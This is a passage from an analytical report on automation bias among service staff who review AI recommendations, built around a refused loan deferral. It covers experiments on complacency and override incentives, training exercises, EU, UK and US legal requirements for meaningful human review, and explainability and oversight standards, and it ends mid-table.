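A refund experiment was more like the borrower's call, because the AI's report left out a missing charger that the customer had mentioned. Feeling less accountable was clearly associated with complacency only when participants had both a detailed procedure to follow and several urgent tasks waiting. However, they only read about the urgent tasks, which is easier than facing a real queue.

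Le and Kunz also varied what participants expected their employer to judge them on. Some expected to be judged on following the claims procedure, and others on the result, including customer satisfaction and the company's interests. In a warranty case, the AI's letter blamed the customer's home power supply, although a diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect inside the television. More complacent participants were more inclined than less complacent ones to accept wrong output when they expected to be judged on procedure, but not when they expected to be judged on results. On average, the two groups were similarly inclined to accept it.

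Judging loan staff by results would also cause problems, because a customer-satisfaction score would reward them for granting every request. It is fairer to judge them on whether the decision was right given the facts they had or could have obtained by asking.

Adding a second checker does not necessarily help. In an experiment on clinic appointments, complacency reduced participants' willingness to check the AI's schedule only when they believed their work was closely tied to a team's. Le and Kunz suggest that people in teams expect someone else to catch the problem. This explanation is uncertain because the instructions also differed in how much damage a mistake would do. Still, a lender that adds a supervisor's approval should make clear whether the employee or the supervisor has to ask the caller about her job.

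### When accepting is the safer choice

Many employers would find it natural to make staff justify overriding a recommendation but not accepting one. The emissions experiment showed that the extra work alone makes people reject fewer suggestions. Blame can discourage overrides much more strongly.

Suppose a supervisor examines every override, so every mistaken one comes to light, while only one wrongly accepted refusal in 20 does, because refused borrowers rarely complain. The employee gets the same reprimand for either mistake. If *p* is the chance that the refusal is wrong, accepting it carries a risk of *p*/20 and overriding it a risk of 1 − *p*. Overriding is safer for the employee only when

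*p*/20 > 1 − *p*

that is, when *p* is above 20/21, or about 95%. For the borrower, the calculation is very different. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful deferral, the employee should override whenever 5*p* > 1 − *p*, which means whenever *p* is above one in six. Between 17% and 95%, the employee protects herself by doing the wrong thing.

If the supervisor checked accepted refusals as thoroughly as overrides, the employee's threshold would fall to 50%. To bring it down to 17%, the lender would also have to treat a missed wrongful refusal as five times as serious as a mistaken deferral. Checking the same random share of both kinds of decision has the same effect on the threshold and takes less time. Scoring staff on following suggestions raises the threshold, because it penalizes every override, including correct ones.

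The figures are invented, but workers do report this kind of pressure. *Between the Algorithm and a Hard Place*, published by Tech Policy Press, found that most workers in similar automated conditions who lost their jobs lost them for failing to obey "optimized" instructions. The interviewees included Uber and Amazon Flex workers, whose position differs from that of a salaried loan servicer. Still, a loan servicer who has seen a colleague warned for too many overrides may also conclude that overriding the system could put their job at risk.

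### Losing the skill to decide alone

An employee who has relied on a tool for years may no longer be able to judge a case without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people over four weeks as they judged whether information was true or false. A chatbot's help raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. When they judged new items without the chatbot later in each session, their accuracy fell from one week to the next.

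Their accuracy at the start of each new session showed no comparable fall, so they seem to have recovered between sessions. This suggests that people rely on the chatbot and need time to readjust, with little sign of permanent loss. They gained no lasting skill from it either. Service staff who use a tool all day might not get such a break, and a four-week study can't show what happens over two years.

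Other evidence, however, suggests that staff can learn from AI tools. Support staff at the software company still worked faster during outages than before they had the tool, and the novices in *Tool and Trainer?* were better calibrated when they later worked without the AI. What people retain may depend on what the tool did for them. An employee can learn solutions to technical faults from a tool that shows her good ones, but a recommendation to "refuse" gives her no practice in asking why a caller needs more time, a skill she needs when the record is out of date.

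The hotline staff in Allegheny County had learned their job before they had a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this helped them. A lender could give new staff the same start by letting them handle deferrals without the AI's recommendation for some weeks, and could later switch the recommendation off for a small random share of calls. Those calls would take longer, but they would let the lender measure how accurate staff are unaided, which it can't do from override logs.

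### An override exercise for the deferral call

A practice session could go through the borrower's call step by step, with a trainer playing the borrower. The trainer would mention the job loss only if the employee asked why the borrower needs the deferral or whether anything has changed. Some of the steps have stronger evidence behind them than others.

| Step | In the deferral call | Evidence |
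|---|---|---|
| Check the record | Employment reads "stable", but nobody has updated it since March. The account notes mention no hardship. | Moderate. Students who avoided a wrong repair had checked more readings, as Bahner and colleagues found, but some checked everything and still erred. |
| Ask what the tool could not know | "Has anything changed in your work or income since March?" | Untested in these experiments. The step rests on the reasoning about missing information. |
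| Decide | Policy allows a deferral after a loss of income. Grant one month now and decide on the second when proof arrives. | Indirect. Feedback on their own and the algorithm's accuracy made people more selective, as Liang and colleagues found. |
| Log the reason | "Caller reports losing her job nine days ago. Employment entry dates from March. Letter requested." | Mixed. Extra work discourages overrides, while expecting to justify a decision may encourage checking. |
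| Escalate if authority is lacking | Tell the supervisor the new fact and keep the refusal from taking effect until the supervisor decides. | Indirect. Hotline staff overrode about a third of "mandatory" labels although each override needed approval. |

The whole case depends on asking the caller, which is also the least tested step. A lender could test it cheaply by showing the question on screen to a random half of its staff and counting how many unrecorded changes each half finds.

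The log entry should be equally short for both decisions. An employee who confirms the refusal could write "asked about changes, none reported", which takes a few seconds and shows a reviewer that she asked. Escalation also needs a time limit, because a borrower whose payment is due tomorrow gains little from an answer next week.

Staff need to practise on more than one call, and the tool should be right in some of them, because a set in which every refusal is wrong would teach staff to overturn everything. For example, a set could include 20 calls in which the tool recommends refusal. Twelve of the refusals are right, five are wrong because of something the account does not show, and three are wrong because the tool applied the wrong rule. The set could also include four calls involving a hardship that the tool fails to flag, since practice at spotting wrong refusals may not help staff notice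 missed hardships.

An employee who overturns six of the eight wrong refusals and two of the 12 right ones makes 16 correct decisions out of 20. Her detection rate is 75% and her false-override rate about 17%, a ratio of 4.5. With a tool that is 90% accurate, that is half the 9 needed when both mistakes do equal harm, but well above the 1.8 needed when a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm. She is ready to review refusals. Before she reviews recommendations to grant, where the required ratio is 45, she needs a separate set of calls and probably much more practice.

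## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Most of the recommendations that service staff handle fall outside the laws on automated decisions. These laws cover decisions with serious consequences for a person, such as refusing credit, insurance or a benefit. If a tool drafts a reply about a late parcel and an employee sends it unread, the retailer has probably broken none of them. Refusing to let a borrower put off two payments is a borderline case, and each law sets the boundary differently.

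### When the EU AI Act treats a tool as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems and lists the uses that qualify. The three that matter most for service staff are evaluating individuals' creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, and deciding who receives essential public benefits. Car and home insurance are not on the list.

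According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human reviewer does not change a tool's classification, which depends only on its intended purpose. A supplier can't make a credit-scoring tool low-risk by requiring an employee to confirm each score. Some listed tools are exempt from the high-risk classification because they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. For example, software that transcribes and summarises a benefits officer's conversation with an applicant is exempt if the officer is present and can check the summary. A tool that profiles people, for instance by predicting their finances or reliability, does not qualify for this exemption.

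The draft describes a creditworthiness evaluation as an assessment of a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe. It does not mention payment deferrals. A tool that recommends refusing the borrower because it predicts a default fits that description, but one that only looks up the deferral rule and compares it with her employment entry probably does not.

The lender could argue that the draft excludes even the first tool, because it leaves out customer support before or after a credit decision and the monitoring of loans already granted. Both exclusions are narrow. Support tools must not assess creditworthiness themselves, and monitoring must serve only the lender's internal risk control. A deferral tool, however, affects what the borrower gets. The kind of loan could also matter, since the draft does not treat leisure and travel loans as essential services. The consultation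 ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission has until August 2027 to publish final guidelines, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk tool to make it transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide instructions for use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, under which the instructions cover the tool's purpose, expected accuracy, known circumstances that affect accuracy, and arrangements for human oversight. A warning that employment entries may be months old would belong in the deferral tool's instructions. The supplier has to include information that helps explain an output only "where applicable", so the Act does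 not clearly require the screen to show a reason for each refusal.

Under Article 14, the supplier must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the tool can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the tool, so a screen with only a "confirm" button would fail this requirement. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording.

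Article 14 also requires the supplier to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, although the experiment with engineering students suggests that a warning alone gives weak protection. The Act sets no minimum detection rate. A regulator could still treat a very low rate as a sign that people cannot oversee the tool effectively, but nobody has yet tested that interpretation on a tool like this.

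Article 26 requires the lender itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lender that lets staff override the tool but marks them down whenever they do will struggle to show that they have real authority. The lender must also make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. The employment entry from March is the lender's data, so the supplier could reasonably blame the lender for a refusal based on it.

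The lender must also inform its workers before it introduces the tool, tell borrowers that it uses the tool to help make decisions about them, and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. The Act specifies that logs must identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A lender could therefore keep every log the Act requires and still be unable to find out who overrode a refusal or why.

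### Later deadlines and a weaker training duty

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the EU published in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses.

The Act will cover tools already in service by then only if their design changes significantly after that date, although suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that installs its tool in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could avoid the high-risk duties indefinitely. Suppliers frequently replace language models, so whether the Act covers a tool will often depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

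The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the stricter duty did not suit every company and was a burden on smaller ones.

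Article 4 covers AI systems in general, including the retailer's tool for drafting replies about parcels. The change matters most for such tools, because Article 26 will still require competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems from December 2027. The Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 26. Article 4 is not on the list of provisions that carry fines of that size, though member states can set their own penalties.

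A general course could have met even the old wording of Article 4. Neither version requires practice with a tool's own failures, although there is better evidence for such practice than for a general course.

### What the borrower may ask under the AI Act

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a company bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system. The explanation must cover the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

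The right to an explanation exists even when an employee made the final decision. If the deferral tool is high-risk, the borrower could ask what it recommended, what the employee did with the recommendation and why the lender refused. An answer that described only the software would omit the employee's role and the lender's reasons. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. To do that, this borrower would need to know that the lender believed she was still employed.

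It is unclear when the right under Article 86 begins. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify tools as high-risk, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. A borrower could argue that she already has the right because the Act lists the use. The lender could reply that no tool is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The lender's reading seems more natural, but the text does not settle the matter.

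### GDPR Article 22 and the Court of Justice

Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, the rules depend instead on whether a person really took part in the decision. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person affected has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, the company must let that person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

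EU data protection regulators set out in 2018 what human review must involve for a decision to fall outside Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data and do more than make a token gesture. The company should also record in its data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made it harder to rely on a nominal reviewer. A bank had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also wanted to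 avoid a gap in which the agency owed the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

Under the ruling, if an outside supplier scores deferral requests and the lender's staff confirm nearly every refusal, the supplier's score may count as the decision, whatever the lender's procedure states. The ruling concerned an outside agency, so applying it to a tool that the lender runs itself requires further argument. Staff could also have an innocent reason for agreeing so often, since the advice of a very accurate tool would seldom need overturning.

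A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned what a company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data, in a form an ordinary person could understand. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

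The court thus accepted something close to a counterfactual explanation, and the words "actually applied" come close to requiring that the explanation be faithful. Even a well-written rationale would not meet that standard if it attributed a refusal to employment stability when the real cause was an old late payment. As the Uber drivers' case showed, however, this right to an explanation of a decision's logic may depend on a finding that the decision was solely automated. If an employee properly reviewed the refusal, the borrower may have to rely on Article 86 instead.

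### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

Four new articles replaced the UK's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive information, such as information about health. Article 22C requires companies to tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

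Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the ICO describes the reform as replacing a prohibition that had exceptions with a right to challenge decisions, backed by safeguards. A lender can now automate many refusals openly if it provides the safeguards. The use of sensitive information is still restricted. If the borrower explains that she lost the job because of illness, the lender would need her explicit consent or another special legal ground to use that fact in a fully automated decision.

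Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can really affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
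- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

Reviewers should apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must come before the company applies the decision, and the company should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement, so an employee who only enters a caller's answers and reads out the result has not reviewed the decision.

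A lender can still check random samples to measure how well its reviews work, but only in addition to reviewing every refusal.

Under the draft, a system that merely applies a simple rule set by a person does not make a "decision" of its own. If the lender's rule is to refuse a deferral whenever the employment field reads "stable", the lender could argue that these safeguards do not apply, even though the field is out of date. A tool that weighs the borrower's payment history and predicted risk clearly does make a decision. The draft also treats the effect of a decision as dependent on the person's situation. A refused deferral may only inconvenience a borrower with savings but be disastrous for one who has just lost her job. A company that cannot reliably tell such people apart, as this lender cannot from its records, should apply the safeguards to all of them.

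The guidance is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and a final version is to follow (ICO, 2026). The articles already apply, so companies are bound by a test that the guidance explains only provisionally.

### Token review and the duty to inquire

The word "meaningful" encourages token review because a company can document most of what the criteria require without catching more mistakes. It can write authority into job descriptions, put staff through a course and add a box where they record that they considered the data. None of the five criteria refers to how many wrong recommendations reviewers catch. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and the ICO's recruitment inspection found the same.

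In its draft, the ICO does ask that the reviewer have an actual effect on the outcome, and it calls its list non-exhaustive, so a regulator could consider more than the paperwork. A fixed minimum override rate would be clearer but worse, because staff could meet it by overturning good recommendations.

The fifth criterion directs the reviewer to the data used to make the decision, which is a more serious weakness in the deferral case. An employee could carefully study the payment history, the employment entry and the tool's reasons, and still refuse the borrower because none of them shows the job loss. No criterion expressly requires the employee to ask her whether anything has changed.

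English law already imposes such a duty on public bodies. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. Public bodies must also keep an open mind and not follow a policy so rigidly that they ignore an individual's circumstances. These duties concern how an official reaches a decision, so they apply whether or not software advised the official. A council officer who follows a recommendation to refuse a benefit can't avoid these duties by showing that a person made the final choice. On this argument, the dispute over how much human involvement is enough matters less in the public sector, because an official who considered only what the software showed may have acted unlawfully however that dispute is resolved.

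Under the duty to inquire, courts generally let the public body decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if its inquiries were unreasonable. A person must go to court to enforce the duty, usually within three months. The duty does not bind private lenders, so this borrower could not use it.

### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for companies that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. The rules cover significant decisions, including those on lending. Companies must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it reached its result, and usually let people opt out or appeal to a person. Companies already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

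A company avoids these duties if a human is involved in the decision. To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyse that output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The words "any other information" help the borrower more than the ICO's fifth criterion does. Once she mentions the job loss, an employee who ignores it has not analysed all the relevant information. But if she does not mention it, the test does not clearly require the employee to ask.

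The lender's tool may fall outside the rules for another reason. They are part of the California Consumer Privacy Act, which exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That includes most of what a lender holds about its borrowers. The three-part test is therefore more likely to apply to other companies that make significant decisions about people in California, such as employers, than to this lender.

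### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lending law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but it does not require a human reviewer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender normally has 30 days to notify the applicant and must either state the principal reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

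The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered or scored, which amounts to a legal duty of faithfulness. If the lender's system refuses someone because of a late payment two years ago, a notice that cites her employment instead breaks the rule, even if what it says about her employment is true. Where an employee made the judgment, the reasons must come from the factors in the applicant's record that the employee actually reviewed. A lender that lets staff decide but copies the software's reason codes into every letter risks giving reasons the staff didn't use.

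This may or may not cover the borrower's call. Regulation B defines credit to include the right to defer payment of a debt, so a request to put off two payments could count as an application. But its definition of adverse action excludes action a lender takes on an account because of default or delinquency. A borrower who is up to date therefore has a stronger claim to be given reasons than one who has fallen behind, although the borrower who has fallen behind probably needs them more.

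The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these duties to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender can't excuse a missing explanation by saying that its algorithm is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that a lender must not use the closest phrase from a sample form if that phrase does not reflect the real reason. The Bureau has since reduced its reliance on guidance, and withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The circulars only interpret duties that come from the Act and Regulation B, so those duties apply whether or not the circulars remain in effect.

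Since 2014, Regulation X has also required many mortgage servicers that refuse a loan modification to give specific reasons and to have any appeal reviewed by staff who did not make the first decision. A two-month deferral is usually not a modification, so the borrower would probably have no such appeal.

Freddie Mac buys mortgages from American lenders and sets contract terms for the companies that service those loans. Since March 2026, the terms have required a servicer that uses AI to maintain policies for managing AI risks, assign responsibility for managing them, and monitor and audit its AI systems. The servicer must also be able to describe its use of AI if Freddie Mac asks. These terms cover the servicer's overall management of AI and do not set out how an employee should check a particular refusal, but they give the servicer a reason to keep records of how its tool performs.

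### The requirements compared

| | Knowledge | Information | Authority | Timing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, high-risk tools, from December 2027 | The tool's limits, automation bias and how to interpret output | The supplier's instructions and any tools for interpretation | To disregard, override or reverse output | While the tool is in use | Tool logs for at least six months |
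| **GDPR Article 22**, with regulators' guidance | Competence to change the decision | All the relevant data | To change the decision | During the decision, or on request after an automated one | Degree and stage of human involvement |
| **UK Articles 22A to 22D**, with the ICO's draft | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | The data and factors behind the decision | To alter the decision | Every decision, before it takes effect | How the person was involved |
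| **California** | How to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | To make or change the decision | When making the decision | None in the test itself |
| **US Regulation B** | No requirement for a reviewer | The factors actually considered or scored | No requirement for a reviewer | Notice normally within 30 days | Application records for 25 months |

### The incentive to claim that a person decided

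Under the GDPR, the UK articles and the California rules, the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply when a human adequately reviews the decision. This gives companies a reason to invest in real review, but also to claim that cursory review is real. The AI Act's high-risk rules and Regulation B do not create these incentives, because a company keeps its duties even if it adds a reviewer.

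Suppose a UK lender's tool recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. The lender has three options, with invented figures for each:

| | Staff time | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Staff review each refusal for five minutes | 83 hours | 40 |
| The lender automates refusals openly, and 30 borrowers ask for a half-hour human review | 15 hours | 20 |
| Staff spend 15 seconds confirming each refusal | 4 hours | 0 |

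The 15-second check costs the least but does nothing for borrowers. If the lender presents it as meaningful, borrowers also lose the right to human intervention that they would have had if the decision were openly automated. The five-minute review corrects the most mistakes, but the 60 borrowers who are still wrongly refused have no right under Article 22C to a second review. A lender can avoid this by reviewing every refusal and also letting borrowers contest the result, though the law doesn't require it to do both.

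The UK reform weakens the incentive to pretend that a human made the decision, because a lender that cannot afford real review can now automate openly in most cases. Under the GDPR, the lender must first fit one of the three exceptions, so passing off an automated decision as human remains more tempting. In both places, the risk of being caught has to outweigh the savings to deter this. After the Uber drivers' case, a company that keeps no records of its reviews takes a real risk.

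Companies may collect the wrong evidence of human review. A lender worried about a court case might encourage staff to overturn a few recommendations each week to prove that they use their own judgment, but most random overrides of an accurate tool are mistakes. Notes of what the employee asked and how the borrower answered would be better evidence, including when the employee upheld the refusal.

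## What technical standards ask of an explanation

The AI Act requires overseers to be able to interpret a tool's output, but it does not specify what the screen should show or how a supplier could prove that staff understand it. EU product law often works this way. Since 1985, as the European Ombudsman explains, legislation has set essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. If a company follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has accepted for a particular law, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

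Several general standards on explanation and oversight apply to agent-assist tools, although they were written for AI systems of every kind. The lender mainly needs to know whether any of them contains a test that its deferral screen could fail.

### Four principles from NIST

NIST, the US government's measurement institute, has reduced a good explanation to four principles. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define them roughly as follows:

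- **Explanation.** The system supplies evidence or reasons for its output.
- **Meaningful.** The intended users can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects what produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The note beside the refusal, "stable employment, no hardship on file", satisfies the first principle and probably the second. It satisfies the third only if those two entries led to the refusal, which a faithfulness test could check.

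The fourth principle would probably not help the borrower, though it looks the most promising for her. Phillips and colleagues describe two ways a system can reach its limits. A user may give it something outside its subject, such as a picture of an apple when the software identifies birds, or its confidence may be too low, as with a blurred photograph of a bird. Neither applies to the borrower's request to put off two payments. The tool is meant for such requests, and it may be very confident because nothing in the record suggests that the employment entry is wrong.

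A designer could make the tool withhold its recommendation when the employment entry is too old. A limit of one year would prevent some mistakes, but not one about a job lost nine days ago. A limit of one week would prevent that mistake, but the tool would then withhold its recommendation on nearly every call. The lender therefore still needs its staff to ask customers whether their employment has changed.

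The principles can also conflict. An accurate, full account of a model's calculation may be useless to an employee on the phone, while a short, clear one may leave out most of what happened. Phillips and colleagues give the example of the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which does not explain why forecasters issued it but suits people who need to move quickly. They add that what people find meaningful changes as they gain experience, so a new employee and an experienced one may need different explanations. This fits the finding that evidence that helped fact-checkers at first stopped helping them once they had practice.

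None of the four principles has a pass mark. Phillips and colleagues state that the first sets no standard of quality and that researchers were still developing measures for the third. They present the principles as a guide for future measurement and do not cover how people use a deployed system. A tool could therefore follow all four principles even if its users accepted every mistake it made.

### Catalogues and management systems

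The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover explanation in more technical detail in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), known as TS 6254. TS 6254 defines explainability as a property that lets a particular audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. It sorts methods by features such as the audience's expertise and the explanation's completeness and form, which might be a number, a text, a set of examples or a tool for exploring the model. One aim it lists for users is deciding how much to rely on a system.

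TS 6254 describes its contents as guidance and a non-exhaustive list of approaches. A lender could use it to choose between explaining a recommendation with a list of factors and explaining it with similar past cases, but would still have to decide how many wrong refusals staff should catch with either.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for the organisation. A company that follows it must establish, maintain and keep improving a management system for AI, meaning the policies and routines by which it controls its AI systems. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so it can cover both the lender and its supplier. ISO/IEC says a European version is in draft.

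An auditor can check whether such a management system exists and whether the company follows it, but this does not test the deferral screen itself. The lender might have an excellent procedure for investigating complaints about wrong refusals, yet never receive a complaint from a borrower who was wrongly refused and believed what she was told.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, comes closer to testing a product. It defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, separately for groups such as users and accident investigators, so that an assessor can determine which level a system has reached. The levels concern the information a system gives people, so a lender would need a separate test to learn whether that information improves its staff's decisions.

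### The European drafts on oversight

The standard most relevant to Article 14 of the AI Act, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. According to DIN, the German standards body, the public could comment on it from August until 7 October 2026. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3* explains that the draft contains requirements and guidance, applies to every sector and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The lender's supplier would therefore use it more than the lender would.

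The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. If a tool recommends refusing a caller's request to defer a payment, an employee might disregard the recommendation and work out the case from the policy, override it by granting the deferral, or reverse a refusal that has already gone through. Reversing can be very difficult even when the tool allows the other two, for instance if the company has already reported the missed payment to a credit agency.

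The draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. Article 14 mentions only awareness, so a requirement to test would be a considerable step forward. Both clauses and the next one, on interpreting outputs, start on page 21, so the testing clause is less than a page long and can hardly contain a detailed procedure. Suppliers will probably decide how many planted errors to use and how many staff must catch.

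Related standards are also unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is an international draft that offers only guidance, and its comment period ended in February 2026, according to ISO/IEC. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard on logging had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart had just opened for comments. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published practical recommendations in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which it intends to update as the standards develop.

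### British advice on preparing staff

UK guidance focuses more on the people who use a tool. The ICO wrote it with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It sets out good practice and is not a statutory code (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, *Part 2*).

ICO's *Task 5* covers the training of "implementers", the staff who use a model's results to reach a decision. They should learn which links in the data produced a result, judge from their own knowledge of the field which of those links matter, and combine these with what they know about the person. The training should also cover two opposite errors, automation bias and "automation-distrust bias", the second of which leads people to disregard good advice because they are sceptical of the technology. According to the guidance, staff may follow a tool because they fear being held liable for disagreeing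 with it.

The most valuable advice for the borrower is that staff should apply results to the individual case. A model's output reflects patterns across many people. Even if 80% of borrowers with a similar record default, one who lost her job last week and starts another next month may still repay. This advice goes further than the ICO's legal criterion that reviewers consider the data behind a decision, because staff would also consider what they know about the person.

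Some of the recommended training seems less useful in a contact centre. The ICO suggests teaching staff about the statistical methods behind a system, including confidence intervals and error bars, but an employee with six minutes for a call will seldom see an error bar. It also suggests demonstrating what data science can do well. Snyder and colleagues' experiment suggests that demonstrating a tool's strengths may also make people readier to accept its advice, whether right or wrong. The checklist does not include practice with planted failures, which is better supported by evidence.

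The checklist also records only whether a company has trained its staff to do these things. A lender could tick every box without checking whether anyone had learned to spot a wrong refusal.

In the UK, the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. Courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, and the ICO will have to consider it when enforcing the law, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

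### Turning a duty into questions

While the European standards remain unfinished, researchers from Italian universities and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo have tried to turn the AI Act's technical requirements into a checklist. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) considers a tool that uses another company's language model to score job applicants. The checklist has 94 items, with 488 questions attached to them. The supplier's developers answer the questions with evidence, such as test results or design documents, and its compliance team uses these answers to show that the tool satisfies every item.

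Forty of the questions concern Article 14, and nine of those are about the power to disregard, override or reverse an output. The nine include when it would be right to override, how the tool alerts staff to such a situation, whether staff can override in cases that nobody foresaw, and whether their corrections feed into later versions. A supplier can easily affirm that staff can override the output, but when it has to describe what happens in an unforeseen case, it may discover that its screen offers no way to record such a case.

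The table applies four of the questions, in shortened form, to the loan-deferral tool. The answers and measurements are invented.

| Guiding question | An answer that would look acceptable | A result the lender could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation accurately reflect how the tool produced its output, and how do you verify this? | "The screen lists the most important factors." | How often changing a listed factor changes the score |
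| How do you verify that users interpret the output correctly? | "In a survey, 90% found the screen clear." | The share of planted errors that staff catch |
| Which design choices reduce automation bias? | "A banner warns that the tool can be wrong." | The detection rate with and without the banner |
| How do you log and trace overrides? | "The system stores the user's name and the time." | How often a reviewer can tell from the log why staff overrode |

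The first two questions are particularly good because they are about how the supplier verifies its claims. For the second, Punzi and colleagues mention a user survey as one possible method. That would be a poor choice, because confidence and the number of missed mistakes rose together in the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment. In another question, they suggest comparing versions that show users different amounts of information, which could yield much better evidence if the supplier counted the mistakes users caught. The toolkit sets no pass mark, and Punzi and colleagues leave its empirical evaluation to future work.

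They also point out that a supplier that builds on a closed language model receives only general information about it, while the authorities receive the fuller technical documentation. The supplier remains responsible for the finished tool but may be unable to explain how the model works, and no checklist can solve this problem. Tests of behaviour, such as changing the employment field and rerunning the case, partly avoid it because they don't require access to the model's internals.

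### An illustrative specification for the deferral screen

The specification below combines these documents with the experimental evidence. It is not an existing standard, and its thresholds are examples that a lender would have to adjust.

| Element | On the borrower's call | Source of the idea | Pass-or-fail test |
|---|---|---|---|
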